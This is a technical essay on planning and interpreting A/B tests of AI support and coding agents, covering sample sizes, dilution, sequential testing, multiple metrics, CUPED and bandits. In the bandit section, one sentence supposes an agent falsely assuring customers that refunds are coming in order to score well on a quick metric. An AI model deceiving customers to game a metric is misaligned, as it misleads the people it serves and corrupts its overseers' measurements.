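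The required sample size also depends on whether the effect is in percentage points or per cent. A "2% lift" on a 70% resolution rate is a rise of 1.4 points, to 71.4%. Detecting that takes about 16,600 conversations per group, twice as many as a rise of 2 points.

### Several conversations from one customer

The figures so far assume independent conversations, but one customer's results tend to be alike. Suppose each customer has m conversations, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of the customer's total number of successes is

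mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. With three conversations per customer and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. The shop then needs about 11,300 conversations per group to detect a 2-point gain, and the experiment takes 23 days instead of 16.

Running an experiment for longer adds less information when the same customers keep coming back than when new ones arrive. Suppose the shop doubles the length of its experiment and each customer has six conversations instead of three. The design effect rises to 2.0, so twice as many conversations provide only 1.4 times as much information. At this correlation, one customer's conversations can't provide more information than five independent conversations, however many the customer has.

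Real customers also differ in how often they write. The method that Zhou and colleagues propose handles this by counting customers rather than conversations. In a slightly simplified notation, the number of customers needed per group is

k = 15.68 × h/δ², with h = Var(S − R × N)/μ²

Here N is the number of conversations a customer had, S is the number that succeeded, R is the overall success rate and μ is the average of N. S − R × N is how many more successes the customer had than expected at the overall rate. The shop can calculate h from past logs, but the logs must cover the same length of time as the planned experiment, because h depends on how many conversations each customer has.

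Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five users who had between one and ten sessions each. Detecting a 5-point gain with this method would require 949 users per group, who would have about 3,990 sessions. The ordinary formula gives 1,440 sessions. For a test at Apple, the ordinary formula gave a length of one week on 10% of daily traffic, and the corrected formula gave four weeks.

### When a change affects few conversations

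Many changes to an agent make no difference to most of its work. Suppose the shop rewrites only its instructions for gift cards, which come up in a tenth of conversations, and this raises the resolution rate in those conversations from 70% to 75%. Across all conversations the rate rises by just 0.5 points. If the shop analyses everything, it needs

n = 2 × 0.7025 × 0.2975 × 7.84/0.005² ≈ 131,000 conversations per group

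which takes almost nine months. If it compares only the gift-card conversations, it needs 1,250 of them per group. It has to wait for about 12,500 conversations per group to collect those, which takes 25 days.

In general, if a change affects a share c of conversations, the average effect across all conversations is c times the effect on the affected ones. An analysis of all conversations therefore needs 1/c² times as many as it would if the change affected every conversation. Analyzing only the affected conversations needs just 1/c times as many in total, because the experiment only has to run until enough affected ones arrive. The rarer the affected conversations are, the more the shop gains by analyzing them separately.

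The filter has to work the same way in both groups. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) sets out two assumptions behind this kind of analysis: whether the change affects someone must not depend on the assigned variant, and the variant must make no difference to everyone else. A filter based on the customer's first message usually meets the first assumption. The shop could use a classifier to mark first messages about gift cards, without giving it information about which prompt is in use.

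A new tool is harder to filter for because only one variant has it. The shop could run the new variant's first step in the background for both groups and select the conversations in which that step would have called the tool. This adds a model call to each conversation. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) examines an approach that needs less computation, which estimates from a sample how strongly the change affects each unit. The estimates have some bias, but it shrinks as the sample grows.

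Two checks can expose a bad filter. The affected conversations should divide between the groups in the planned ratio, and the unaffected ones should have about the same resolution rate under both prompts. If the new gift-card instructions make the agent worse at handling deliveries, the harm won't appear in the affected-only comparison, but it may appear in the second check.

For an agent with memory, the filter should apply to customers rather than conversations. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes the usual version, which counts everything a user does after first encountering the change, even on days when they don't encounter it again. The analysis then includes a later conversation that goes wrong because of a note the agent made during the gift-card request.

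The shop should also report the effect on its business as a whole. The paper *Zero to Hero* (2021) multiplies the effect among affected users by their share of all users, which it calls trigger-dilute analysis. Here it gives 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points. With 12,500 conversations per group, that estimate has a standard error of 0.18 points, compared with 0.58 for an analysis of all conversations.

The users a change affects may not be typical of all users. In an example from *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022), one group of users is half the size of another, but the change reaches 10% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger one. Affected users from the larger group therefore outnumber those from the smaller group ten to one. If the company later extends the change to everyone, the effect could be quite different from the one it measured.

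### Cursor's semantic-search experiment

Cursor ran into this problem when it tested semantic search, a tool that finds code by its meaning. An agent can use it to answer questions like "where do we handle authentication?" even if the code never uses that word. The alternative, grep, finds text that matches a pattern.

Heule, Jia and Jain report two kinds of test in *Improving agent with semantic search*. In the offline test, they asked agents codebase questions with known correct answers. Agents with both semantic search and grep were on average 12.5% more accurate than agents with grep alone, and the gain ranged from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model.

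In a later A/B test, both groups used the same model, but only one had semantic search. Code retention was 0.3% higher with semantic search overall and 2.6% higher in codebases of at least 1,000 files. Users without semantic search sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction.

Heule and colleagues attribute the smaller live effects to dilution, because the experiment covered all requests, many of which don't need a search. The larger gain in big codebases fits that explanation, since an agent is more likely to need search there. If smaller codebases gained nothing, big ones would have to contain about 12% of the code in the experiment to produce the overall figure (0.3/2.6).

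Dilution is probably only part of the explanation. The offline test measured correct answers, while the live test measured code that survived, and an agent that searches badly can still write good code after a few more attempts. A clearer test would compare only requests that needed a search, chosen by the same rule in both groups. Codebase size is a fair filter because it was fixed before the experiment began, but it only roughly indicates which requests needed a search.

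If retention behaved like the shop's resolution rate and the gains were in percentage points, detecting the 0.3% gain would take about 365,000 observations per group, and detecting the 2.6% gain would take about 4,700. Heule and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and don't say whether they chose the 1,000-file threshold before they saw the results. The direction of the effect is credible because it agrees across two live metrics and every model in the offline test, but its size is much less certain.

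### Whether agents need larger samples

Many practitioners believe that experiments on AI features need far more users than ordinary experiments do. Three essays on tianpan.co give different estimates. *The A/B Testing Trap* puts the increase at three to five times, another essay puts it at two to five times, and a third (2026) suggests that a test of 10,000 users might grow to 50,000 or more. The reasoning is that variation in a language model's answers adds a second source of variance. GrowthBook makes the same argument without giving a number, and none of these sources provides data to support it.

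The variance of a yes/no result already includes the model's randomness, so adding a separate term for it counts it twice. Suppose one agent always resolves requests from 70% of customers and never resolves requests from the other 30%. Another has an independent 70% chance of resolving each request, whichever customer sends it. The second agent is far more random, but if each customer writes only once, both agents' logs will contain about 70% ones and 30% zeros, with the same variance of 0.21.

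The mathematics is the law of total variance, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses to separate a model's randomness from differences between test questions. If customer i has a success rate of pᵢ, then

variance between customers + average variance within customers = total

Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = p̄(1 − p̄)

A shop that estimates variance from its agent's logs has already included the agent's randomness. The variance of a yes/no result can't exceed 0.25, and at a resolution rate of 70% it is already 0.21, so no source of noise could raise the required sample size by more than about a fifth.

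The claim can still be right when a team takes its variance from a different product. Suppose a shop has only ever tested its checkout page, where 5% of visitors buy something, so the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If it used that figure to plan a test of its support agent, it would need 4.4 times as many conversations as it expected. The error comes from using the checkout page's variance, not from the agent's randomness, and the shop could correct it by estimating the variance from a week of the agent's own logs.

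Ignoring repeated outcomes from the same customer can also cause a shortfall of this size. With a correlation of 0.2 between a customer's outcomes, six conversations per customer double the required sample. But for a given overall success rate, more randomness in the agent makes one customer's conversations less alike, which reduces the design effect. The tianpan.co essay that gives the two-to-five figure acknowledges that fresh randomness in each session increases the effective sample per user.

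Inaccurate graders are a better reason to plan for more data. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 shrinks any true difference between two variants to 0.75 of its size, even if its error rates are the same for both. The shop then needs about 1.8 times as many conversations (1/0.75²). If the grader's errors halve the difference, the shop needs four times as many.

Metrics with no upper limit, such as a conversation's cost or duration, can vary much more with an agent than with a fixed web page. The remedy is again to measure the agent's own variance, perhaps in a small pilot, as GrowthBook suggests.

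GrowthBook's worked example underestimates the sample size needed. It gives 1,732 sessions per group to detect a rise from 18% to 21% in the use of a tool that suggests replies to support staff. The standard formula gives about 2,730 per group for 80% power; with 1,732, the power would be 61%. The sessions also come from a limited number of employees, each with their own habits, so the design effect could increase the required number much further.

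### How long a small release takes to reveal harm

In a staged release, the groups are very unequal in size. The standard error of the difference is √(σ²/n_new + σ²/n_old), and the smaller group contributes most of it. A test with 10% of traffic on the new version takes about 2.8 times as long as an even split, so the shop would need 45 days instead of 16 to detect a 2-point gain.

Suppose a larger shop with 10,000 conversations a day releases a new version to 1% of customers, and the version lowers the resolution rate from 70% to 65%. For 80% power it needs

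n_new = 7.84 × 0.219 × (1 + 1/99)/0.05² ≈ 695 conversations

At 100 a day, that takes a week. Larger releases reveal the fall sooner.

| Share on the new version | Conversations needed on it | Time | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 695 | 7 days | 35 |
| 10% | 760 | 18 hours | 38 |
| 50% | 1,380 | 7 hours | 69 |

At 1%, the shop needs nine times as long to detect the fall as it does at 10%, though the release hurts no more customers in that time. Once the shop has ruled out faults that show up in a handful of conversations, staying at 1% to look for a moderate loss of quality mostly wastes time.

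When a company has to limit the number of people on the new version, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding spare traffic to the group on the old version. Making that group twice as large as the new version's group shortens the test by 25% compared with equal groups, and making it four times as large shortens the test by 37.5%. They advise against going further because the gains diminish. The method doesn't help a team that already splits all its traffic evenly between the two versions.

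### Why small experiments exaggerate

Suppose the shop plans for a 5-point gain and collects 1,250 conversations per group, but the new prompt's true gain is 1 point. The standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so a measured gain must be at least 3.6 points, more than triple the true gain, to count as significant. Zhou and colleagues show that the smallest significant difference is always about 0.7 times the effect the team planned the test to detect.

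| True gain | Chance of a significant gain | Average measured gain when significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 4.4 points |
| 2 points | 20% | 4.6 points |
| 5 points | 80% | 5.6 points |

A measured gain of about 4.5 points could easily come from a true gain of 1 point or of 2. If the true gain is 1 point, about one in 14 significant results has the wrong sign, which would lead the shop to conclude that a helpful prompt does harm. These errors grow quickly as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulated study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the effect 9.7 times on average and 24% had the wrong sign.

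In 2023, Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported that rounding the corners of square buttons on a web page raised clicks by 55%, with a p-value of 0.037, in a test with 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2% lift would take about 520,000 users per group. They then repeated the test on three websites with about 2.8 million, 2.2 million and 1.9 million users, and measured lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of which was statistically significant.

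Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a wider replication project, *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse*. They ran eight high-powered tests of four popular design changes, with a median of 2.4 million users. Every effect was substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Some of the changes may work better on other websites, but that would not explain why all eight estimates were lower.

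An experiment planned around an exaggerated result will be too small to reliably detect the true effect. If the shop believes its new prompt gained 4.4 points, it will calculate that about 1,600 conversations per group are enough to confirm the gain. If the true gain is 1 point, a test of that size has only a 9% chance of finding a statistically significant gain. When the test fails, the shop may blame a change in its customers rather than the exaggerated first result.

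One remedy is to shrink the estimate towards zero, in proportion to how noisy it is:

adjusted gain = measured gain × τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true effects in the team's past experiments, and the formula assumes those effects average zero. If τ is 1 point and the standard error is 1.8, the multiplier is about 0.23, and a measured gain of 4.4 points shrinks to 1.0 point. The correction depends on a good estimate of τ. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that badly calibrated assumptions can leave most of the exaggeration in place, and that overly optimistic ones can increase it.

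Whether the correction matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes how a selected variant compares with the control from how far its estimate lies from its true performance. A shop choosing between two free prompts can pick the better one without knowing its exact value, but it needs the adjusted figure if it plans to cut its support staff because of a 4.4-point gain.

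### Reading a null result

Cursor ran an online test of a more expensive model for summarising long conversations. It dropped the idea after the model made what Heule and Katz call a "negligible difference" to the agent's quality. They don't give the sample size or a confidence interval.

Without an interval, a reader can't tell whether the experiment ruled out a useful gain or was too small to detect one. Suppose the shop runs a similar test and measures no difference. With 1,250 conversations per group, the 95% interval runs from −3.6 to +3.6 points, so the costlier model could still be much better. With 32,600 per group, it runs from −0.7 to +0.7.

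The shop should compare the interval with the gain that would pay for the change. If the costlier model adds 2 cents to each conversation, and each conversation that needs an employee costs $4, a gain of 0.5 points covers the extra 2 cents. An interval that ends at +0.7 points doesn't rule out a gain that large.

Dilution is a particular risk here, because only long conversations need a summary. If 5% of conversations need one, and the better model raises their success rate by 4 points, the overall gain is 0.2 points. Detecting that would take about 820,000 conversations per group. Comparing only the conversations long enough to need a summary would take about 2,000 per group, which would come from about 40,000 conversations per group. Heule and Katz don't say which comparison Cursor made.

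Cursor's decision was probably sensible even if the experiment was weak, because the extra cost was certain and it was reasonable to require evidence of a benefit before paying it. The same result would not justify replacing a good summariser with a cheaper one. For that, a team needs a non-inferiority margin, as in pre-release tests.

Power is useful for planning an experiment, with an effect size chosen in advance, but the confidence interval is the better guide to interpreting the result. Some teams instead interpret a null result by calculating power from the difference they observed. Kohavi and colleagues show that this adds no information, because power calculated this way depends only on the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of 50%, and any non-significant result gives less, so every null result appears to come from an underpowered experiment, even one with millions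 of users.

### What a team with little traffic can do

A smaller shop with 100 conversations a day can assign 50 to each group daily. It needs 25 days to detect a 5-point gain, more than five months to detect a 2-point gain, and almost two years to detect a 1-point gain. Kohavi and colleagues say that A/B tests become useful with at least thousands of active users, and preferably tens of thousands.

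The small shop can test bigger changes. If it combines a new model, a rewritten prompt and a better search tool into one variant that gains 10 points, it needs only about 290 conversations per group, or six days. It won't learn which change helped, and the gain from one change may mask a loss from another. That is often acceptable early on, when the agent still has large faults.

The shop can also test more of its ideas offline, where running both versions on the same tasks several times makes small differences easier to detect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that this lowers the smallest significant difference between two models from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. The shop can then discard weak ideas and save its live traffic for the few that remain.

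The shop can also get more from the same traffic by having each customer try both prompts. Suppose customers have four conversations each, with a correlation of 0.2. If every customer keeps one prompt, the design effect is 1.6. If each has two conversations with either prompt, in random order, differences between customers cancel out of the comparison and the design effect falls to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the shop needs half as many conversations. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) develops designs of this kind for online tests.

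The saving is smaller for customers who seldom return, and the design works best for agents without memory. A customer who had a bad experience with one prompt may be impatient with the next, which can make the prompts look more alike than they are or bias the comparison towards whichever came first.

Simulated customers provide unlimited traffic. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains how a company could calibrate a model's predictions against past experiments on real people. The calibration works only if the relationship between the predictions and people's behaviour stays the same when the product changes. If that relationship changes, the estimate is biased, and adding more simulated customers makes it more precise without reducing the bias.

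Reading conversations closely takes fewer resources and is often more useful. An essay on tianpan.co suggests that a team may learn more from 200 carefully annotated conversations than from 20,000 that nobody examines. Close reading can reveal why an agent fails, but detecting a small difference between variants still requires a large sample. With 100 conversations per group, the minimum detectable effect is about 18 points.

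A metric based on frequent events may need less data than the one the business cares about. Even with millions of users, the replication project had too little data to measure effects on revenue and purchases in a practical time, so it measured clicks and additions to shopping carts instead. The shop could likewise count how often customers rephrase a request, but it would then need separate evidence that less rephrasing means better service. Statistical methods that remove predictable variation can shorten a test without changing the metric.

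Sometimes the shop has to decide without a conclusive result. If both prompts cost the same, neither is risky, and switching is easy, it can keep the one with the higher measured rate. With 1,250 conversations per group, this picks the better prompt about 71% of the time when the true difference is 1 point and more than 99% of the time when it is 5, so mistakes occur mostly when the prompts are nearly equal. For a change that could send money to the wrong account, the shop should set a stricter standard and rely on thorough tests, a staged release and close monitoring.

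## Early looks, many metrics and noise reduction

Sample-size calculations usually assume that the shop tests its results once, after collecting the planned number of conversations. But a dashboard shows new results every day, and the team will want to stop as soon as the new prompt's lead is statistically significant. Stopping this way with an ordinary test raises the false positive rate far above the intended 5%.

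### Why early looks raise the false-positive rate

Each look at the results is another opportunity for the difference to cross the threshold by chance. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives this risk for two equally good treatments, tested at the 5% level at equally spaced points.

| Looks | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
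| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five separate experiments would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵). Five looks at one experiment have a lower chance because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. But the risk grows with every look, and someone who keeps looking indefinitely will eventually find a significant difference between identical prompts.

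### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is for the shop to choose an end date in advance and not declare a win before then. This needs no extra data, but if the new prompt is much better, half the customers keep the worse one until the end. The shop can still stop early if the new prompt is doing harm, because going back to the old prompt can't create a false win. Spotify's *Choose evaluation strategy* recommends this combination of judging success at the end and testing continuously for deterioration.

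Group-sequential limits allow a planned number of early looks, with a stricter threshold at each so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time, a p-value of 0.0158 for five looks or 0.0106 for ten. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 version is very strict at first and ends close to the usual single-test threshold, falling from 4.56 standard errors to 2.04 over five looks.

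A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one for each look, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the shop can look as often as it likes and stop at any time. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) presents a method of this kind developed for a commercial A/B testing platform, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes one at Adobe.

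A test that stays valid at every look can be understood as a series of bets. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses such bets to decide whether an update has made a model more or less accurate. This is useful for agents that rewrite their own prompts or code, because every rewrite needs a check. The wealth starts at 1, and each new label settles a bet against the hypothesis of no difference. If there is no difference, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check after every label and stop if the wealth reaches 20.

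The shop could use this method on its test suite, counting only the tasks that exactly one of the two prompts passes. If the prompts are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that passes. Suppose the test bets 40% of its wealth on the new prompt each time, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6. Nine wins in a row bring it to 20.7. An ordinary one-sided test with a fixed number of tasks could reach significance with five wins out of five, but it would allow only one look.

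*E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests to verifiers, which are graders that check an agent's work.

### One trial under all three remedies

Pocock worked through a real trial from 1972–74 that compared two drug combinations, CP and CVP, for advanced lymphoma. The main measure was whether a patient's tumour shrank. Five looks, about 25 patients apart, would have shown these results.

| Look | Responses to CP | Responses to CVP | Chi-square |
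|---|---|---|---|
| January 1973 | 3 of 14 | 5 of 11 | 1.63 |
| July 1973 | 11 of 27 | 13 of 24 | 0.92 |
| November 1973 | 18 of 40 | 17 of 36 | 0.04 |
| April 1974 | 18 of 54 | 24 of 48 | 3.25 |
| October 1974 | 23 of 67 | 31 of 59 | 4.25 |

(The April 1974 counts give a chi-square of 2.9 instead of 3.25, which doesn't change any of the conclusions.)

Here chi-square is the difference divided by its standard error, then squared. At the last look, CVP led by 18.2 points with a standard error of 8.8 points, so the difference was 2.06 standard errors.

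For a confidence sequence, the formula that Johari and colleagues give works out to

Λ = √(V/(V + τ²)) × exp(D²τ² / (2V(V + τ²)))

where D is the measured difference, V is its squared standard error and τ is the typical size of the effects the team expects. Λ acts like the wealth in the betting test, so the team can stop when it reaches 20. With D = 0.182, V = 0.0078 and τ = 0.2, it is only 2.4, and no other choice of τ would raise it above 2.5.

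| Rule | Threshold at the last look | 95% interval for CVP's lead | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | 1.96 standard errors | 0.9 to 35.5 points | Yes |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 2.04 | 0.2 to 36.2 | Yes, barely |
| Pocock, five looks | 2.41 | −3.1 to 39.5 | No |
| Confidence sequence | 3.05 | −8.8 to 45.2 | No |

The verdict on the same patients differs between rules because each rule allows for a different amount of looking. A team that chose its rule after seeing the data could pick the verdict it preferred. According to the James Lind Library, the statistician Klim McPherson argued in 1974 that trial plans should state the number and timing of looks in advance.

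### What the remedies cost

Pocock calculated that, for 90% power, a trial with five looks needs up to 20% more patients than a trial with one look. But if the treatments differ by the expected amount, the five-look trial stops with 31% fewer patients on average. With one look, the shop would need 22 days to detect a rise from 70% to 72%. With five looks, it would need at most 26 days, and 15 on average if the rise is real. Going from five looks to 20 would reduce that average by less than 3%.

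Confidence sequences, which provide always-valid tests, usually need more data than group-sequential tests. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* simulated experiments with 14 looks. When the final sample size matched the plan, group-sequential tests had a power of 90% to 93%, compared with 67% to 72% for always-valid tests. Even an ordinary test with its 5% false-positive allowance split equally across the 14 looks reached 75%. But the group-sequential tests' false-positive rate rose to about 7% when the experiment ran well past its planned size.

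An always-valid test helps most when the team can't predict the effect size. Johari and colleagues compared their always-valid test with fixed-size tests on data from more than 40,000 experiments. When they designed the fixed-size test for exactly the right effect, the always-valid test sometimes needed two to three times as much data. When the assumed effect was off by 30% or 50%, the always-valid test typically finished much sooner.

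The shop knows its traffic and receives results once a day, so it would do better with a fixed end date or group-sequential limits.

*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer group-sequential design at Meta that also abandons weak ideas early. Each day from the fifth onward, it calculates the probability that the final result will pass the usual threshold. It launches the change if that probability is high enough and abandons it if the probability is low enough. On about 2,000 past experiments, this cut the average length from 14 days to 8, with roughly the intended error rates. Meta allowed a 10% false-positive rate, which is higher than the shop's.

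### How sequential tests can still go wrong

Returning users can make the data look more informative than they are. Perini and colleagues correct for this by replacing the number of days, t, with an effective number:

effective days = t² / (sum of the correlations between all pairs of days)

The sum includes each day's correlation with itself, which is 1. If the correlation between every pair of different days is 0.1, then 14 days provide as much information as 196/32.2 ≈ 6.1 independent days.

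Outcomes can also change after the shop first counts them, such as when a customer raises a resolved request again. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) found that standard sequential tests can produce far too many false positives when a user's outcome keeps developing. The shop can avoid this by including a conversation only after its seven-day wait ends.

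People also ignore stopping rules. If a team keeps testing a variant that the rule requires them to abandon, the variant gets extra chances to win by luck. Perini and colleagues suggest having an AI agent carry out the decision and explain it, holding back only if a planned check finds faulty data.

Even a valid early stop exaggerates the gain, as small experiments do, so the shop should shrink the estimate in the same way. In its five-look design, the new prompt must lead by at least 3.0 points to win at the first look. If the true gain is 2 points, a win at that look would overstate it by at least 50%.

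### Many metrics

An agent experiment can easily track 20 metrics, such as resolution, cost, response time and the error rate of each tool. If the metrics are independent and the new variant changes none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the team also checks every metric five times without correction, the chance rises to about 95%. Real metrics often move together, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Testing one metric separately in 20 customer groups causes the same problem.

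Pocock recommended giving priority to one measure and using the others as informal checks. The shop could name its main metric before launch, say the share of requests resolved with no repeat contact within seven days, and test it at the full 5% level. If that share doesn't change under the new prompt but conversations get shorter, the apparent effect on length is a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

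For the remaining metrics, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, each needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but an experiment needs about 90% more conversations to keep 80% power on each metric.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the false discovery rate, the average share of announced differences that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest j for which

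p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ 0.05 × j/m

where m is the number of metrics. It then counts the j smallest as significant. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so three metrics pass. Only one would pass under Bonferroni's correction.

The usual version of this method requires assumptions about how the metrics are related. A stricter version that works for any relationship divides the limits by 3.6 here, so none of the 20 metrics would pass. Johari and colleagues proved that the stricter version and Bonferroni's correction remain valid when a team applies them to always-valid p-values and stops the experiment whenever it likes.

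Guardrail metrics, such as the complaint rate, must not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever the main metric shows. If the shop requires a gain on the main metric and a pass on every guardrail, adding guardrails doesn't create more false wins, but it makes good variants harder to release. With five independent guardrails, each with 80% power, a harmless variant passes all five only 33% of the time.

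### Removing predictable variation

Some customers bring easy requests and others bring hard ones, and much of this difference existed before the experiment. CUPED, a method that Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, proposed at Microsoft, uses earlier behaviour to remove it:

adjusted outcome = Y − θ(X − X̄)

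Y is a customer's resolution rate during the experiment, X is the same customer's rate beforehand, and X̄ is the average of X across both groups. If θ is 0.5 and the customers who got the new prompt happened to average 1 point higher than the others beforehand, the adjustment reduces the new prompt's lead by half a point. This doesn't bias the comparison, because random assignment gives both groups the same X on average.

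The best θ is the one that minimises the variance of the adjusted outcome:

Var(Y) + θ²Var(X) − 2θCov(X, Y)

The minimum is at θ = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Substituting that value gives

adjusted variance = Var(Y) × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the sample, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, the method cut variance by about half, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

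The shop would probably save less. Suppose each customer has three conversations before the experiment and three during it, with a correlation of 0.2 between the outcomes of any two. The correlation between the customer's average outcomes before and during the experiment is then 3 × 0.2/(1 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.43, so the adjustment cuts the required sample by 18%. An experiment that needed 23 days would need 19. New customers have no earlier conversations, so their outcomes can't be adjusted. If half the customers are new, the saving falls to about 9%.

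CUPED cannot remove the agent's own randomness either. If all the variation came from the agent, a customer's past results would predict nothing and r would be zero. *A/B Testing AI Features When the Treatment Is Non-Deterministic* (tianpan.co) calls CUPED the single most valuable change for experiments on language models, but says it reduces only the variation between users. That advice suits an agent with many regular users better than one that mostly serves first-time users.

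Adjusting for the topic of the first message can reduce noise for new customers. If the agent resolves 80% of delivery requests and 40% of returns, and a quarter of requests are returns, topic accounts for 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.03 of the total variance of 0.21, so the adjustment reduces the required sample by 14%. The shop must use only information that the variant can't affect. Adjusting for the length of the conversation, for example, could remove part of the new prompt's real effect.

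### Sending more traffic to the apparent winner

An ordinary experiment keeps the split between variants fixed, while adaptive allocation sends more customers to whichever variant seems better as results arrive. Methods for doing this are called bandits, after the problem of choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In one common method, Thompson sampling, the software keeps a range of plausible success rates for each variant. For each new conversation, it draws a random value from each range and uses the variant with the highest value.

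The case for bandits is that an experiment gives some customers a worse prompt while it runs. If the new prompt resolves 2 percentage points more requests and 8,070 conversations go to the old one, about 160 requests go unresolved that the new prompt would have resolved. A bandit would reduce that number. The benefit is larger with ten candidate prompts, because an even split keeps sending nine-tenths of customers to prompts other than the best one.

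Sending more traffic to the leading prompt makes the estimate of the difference less precise, because the groups become as unequal as in a small staged release. The estimate can also be biased, because a prompt with an unlucky start gets too little traffic afterwards to correct its measured rate. Suppose two prompts both have a true rate of 70%. Each handles 100 conversations, and the leader then gets the next 800. On average, the leader ends with a measured rate of 70.3% and the other with 67.4%, a gap of 2.9 points.

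Delayed outcomes also slow the bandit's response. If the shop waits seven days to see whether customers return, it assigns about 7,000 conversations before it can score the first one. A faster signal, such as the customer closing the chat, would let the bandit react sooner, but it would then favour an agent that falsely assures customers their refund is on its way.

Changes in traffic can also bias a bandit's results, as they can in a staged release where the new version's share of traffic grows. If the bandit happens to send more traffic to the new prompt just before a weekend of easier requests, that prompt appears better than it is.

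Always-valid tests solve only part of this. Johari and colleagues proved that their test controls false positives under adaptive allocation if the average success rate of the two variants is known. They did not know how far false positives might rise when the team has to estimate that rate.

Bandits therefore suit choices among many options with quick, reliable outcomes, such as which help article to show first. A fixed split is usually better for deciding whether to release a new agent, because the team needs to know how large the gain is and whether any guardrail metric has worsened.

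### Bayesian decision rules

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing how plausible different effects are before the experiment. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, which describes how plausible those effects are afterwards. Many experiment platforms offer this approach. Supporters often say it allows early looks without any correction, but that depends on the decision rule and on what the team wants to control.

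A popular rule is to stop when the probability that the new variant is better exceeds 95%. Most platforms use a flat prior by default, which treats effects of every size as equally plausible. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* shows that with a flat prior, this rule is exactly equivalent to uncorrected peeking, because the probability equals one minus the one-sided p-value. In Pocock's trial, the probability that CVP was better would have been about 96% at the fourth look, so the team would have stopped there.

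Another rule uses the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit some difference than no difference. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, the Bayes factor equals Λ in the always-valid test. Stopping only when it reaches 20 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, however often the team checks the results.

At the end of Pocock's trial, the flat-prior method gives a 98% probability that CVP was better. The Bayes factor of 2.4, starting from even odds, gives a 71% probability that the treatments differed at all. The figures are so far apart because the flat-prior method assumes that the treatments differ and calculates only the probability that the difference favours CVP, while the 71% comes from a calculation that includes the possibility that they don't differ.

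*Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (Deng, Lu and Chen, 2016) makes the strongest argument for Bayesian early looks. It proves that posterior odds remain valid whenever a team stops, provided that the prior is right, the analysis uses all the data so far, and the decision to stop doesn't depend on future data. A team that stops at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a real effect will be wrong one time in ten. This guarantees the error rate among the wins a team announces, which many teams care about more than the false-positive rate.

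The guarantee depends on an accurate prior. Suppose the shop assumes that half its ideas work, when only one in ten does. When it reports odds of 9 to 1 that an idea works, the correct odds are 1 to 1, and half of such wins are false.

Other Bayesian rules take into account how large a mistake would be. An expected-loss rule stops the test when choosing the better-looking variant would lose little on average, even though the choice may be wrong. With 1,250 conversations per group and a measured gain of 1 point, the expected loss from choosing the new prompt is about 0.34 points under a flat prior. If the shop tolerates an expected loss of 0.5 points, it can stop and switch. When there is no true difference, this rule picks the new variant about half the time, which is harmless unless the new variant is harder to maintain or costs more to run.

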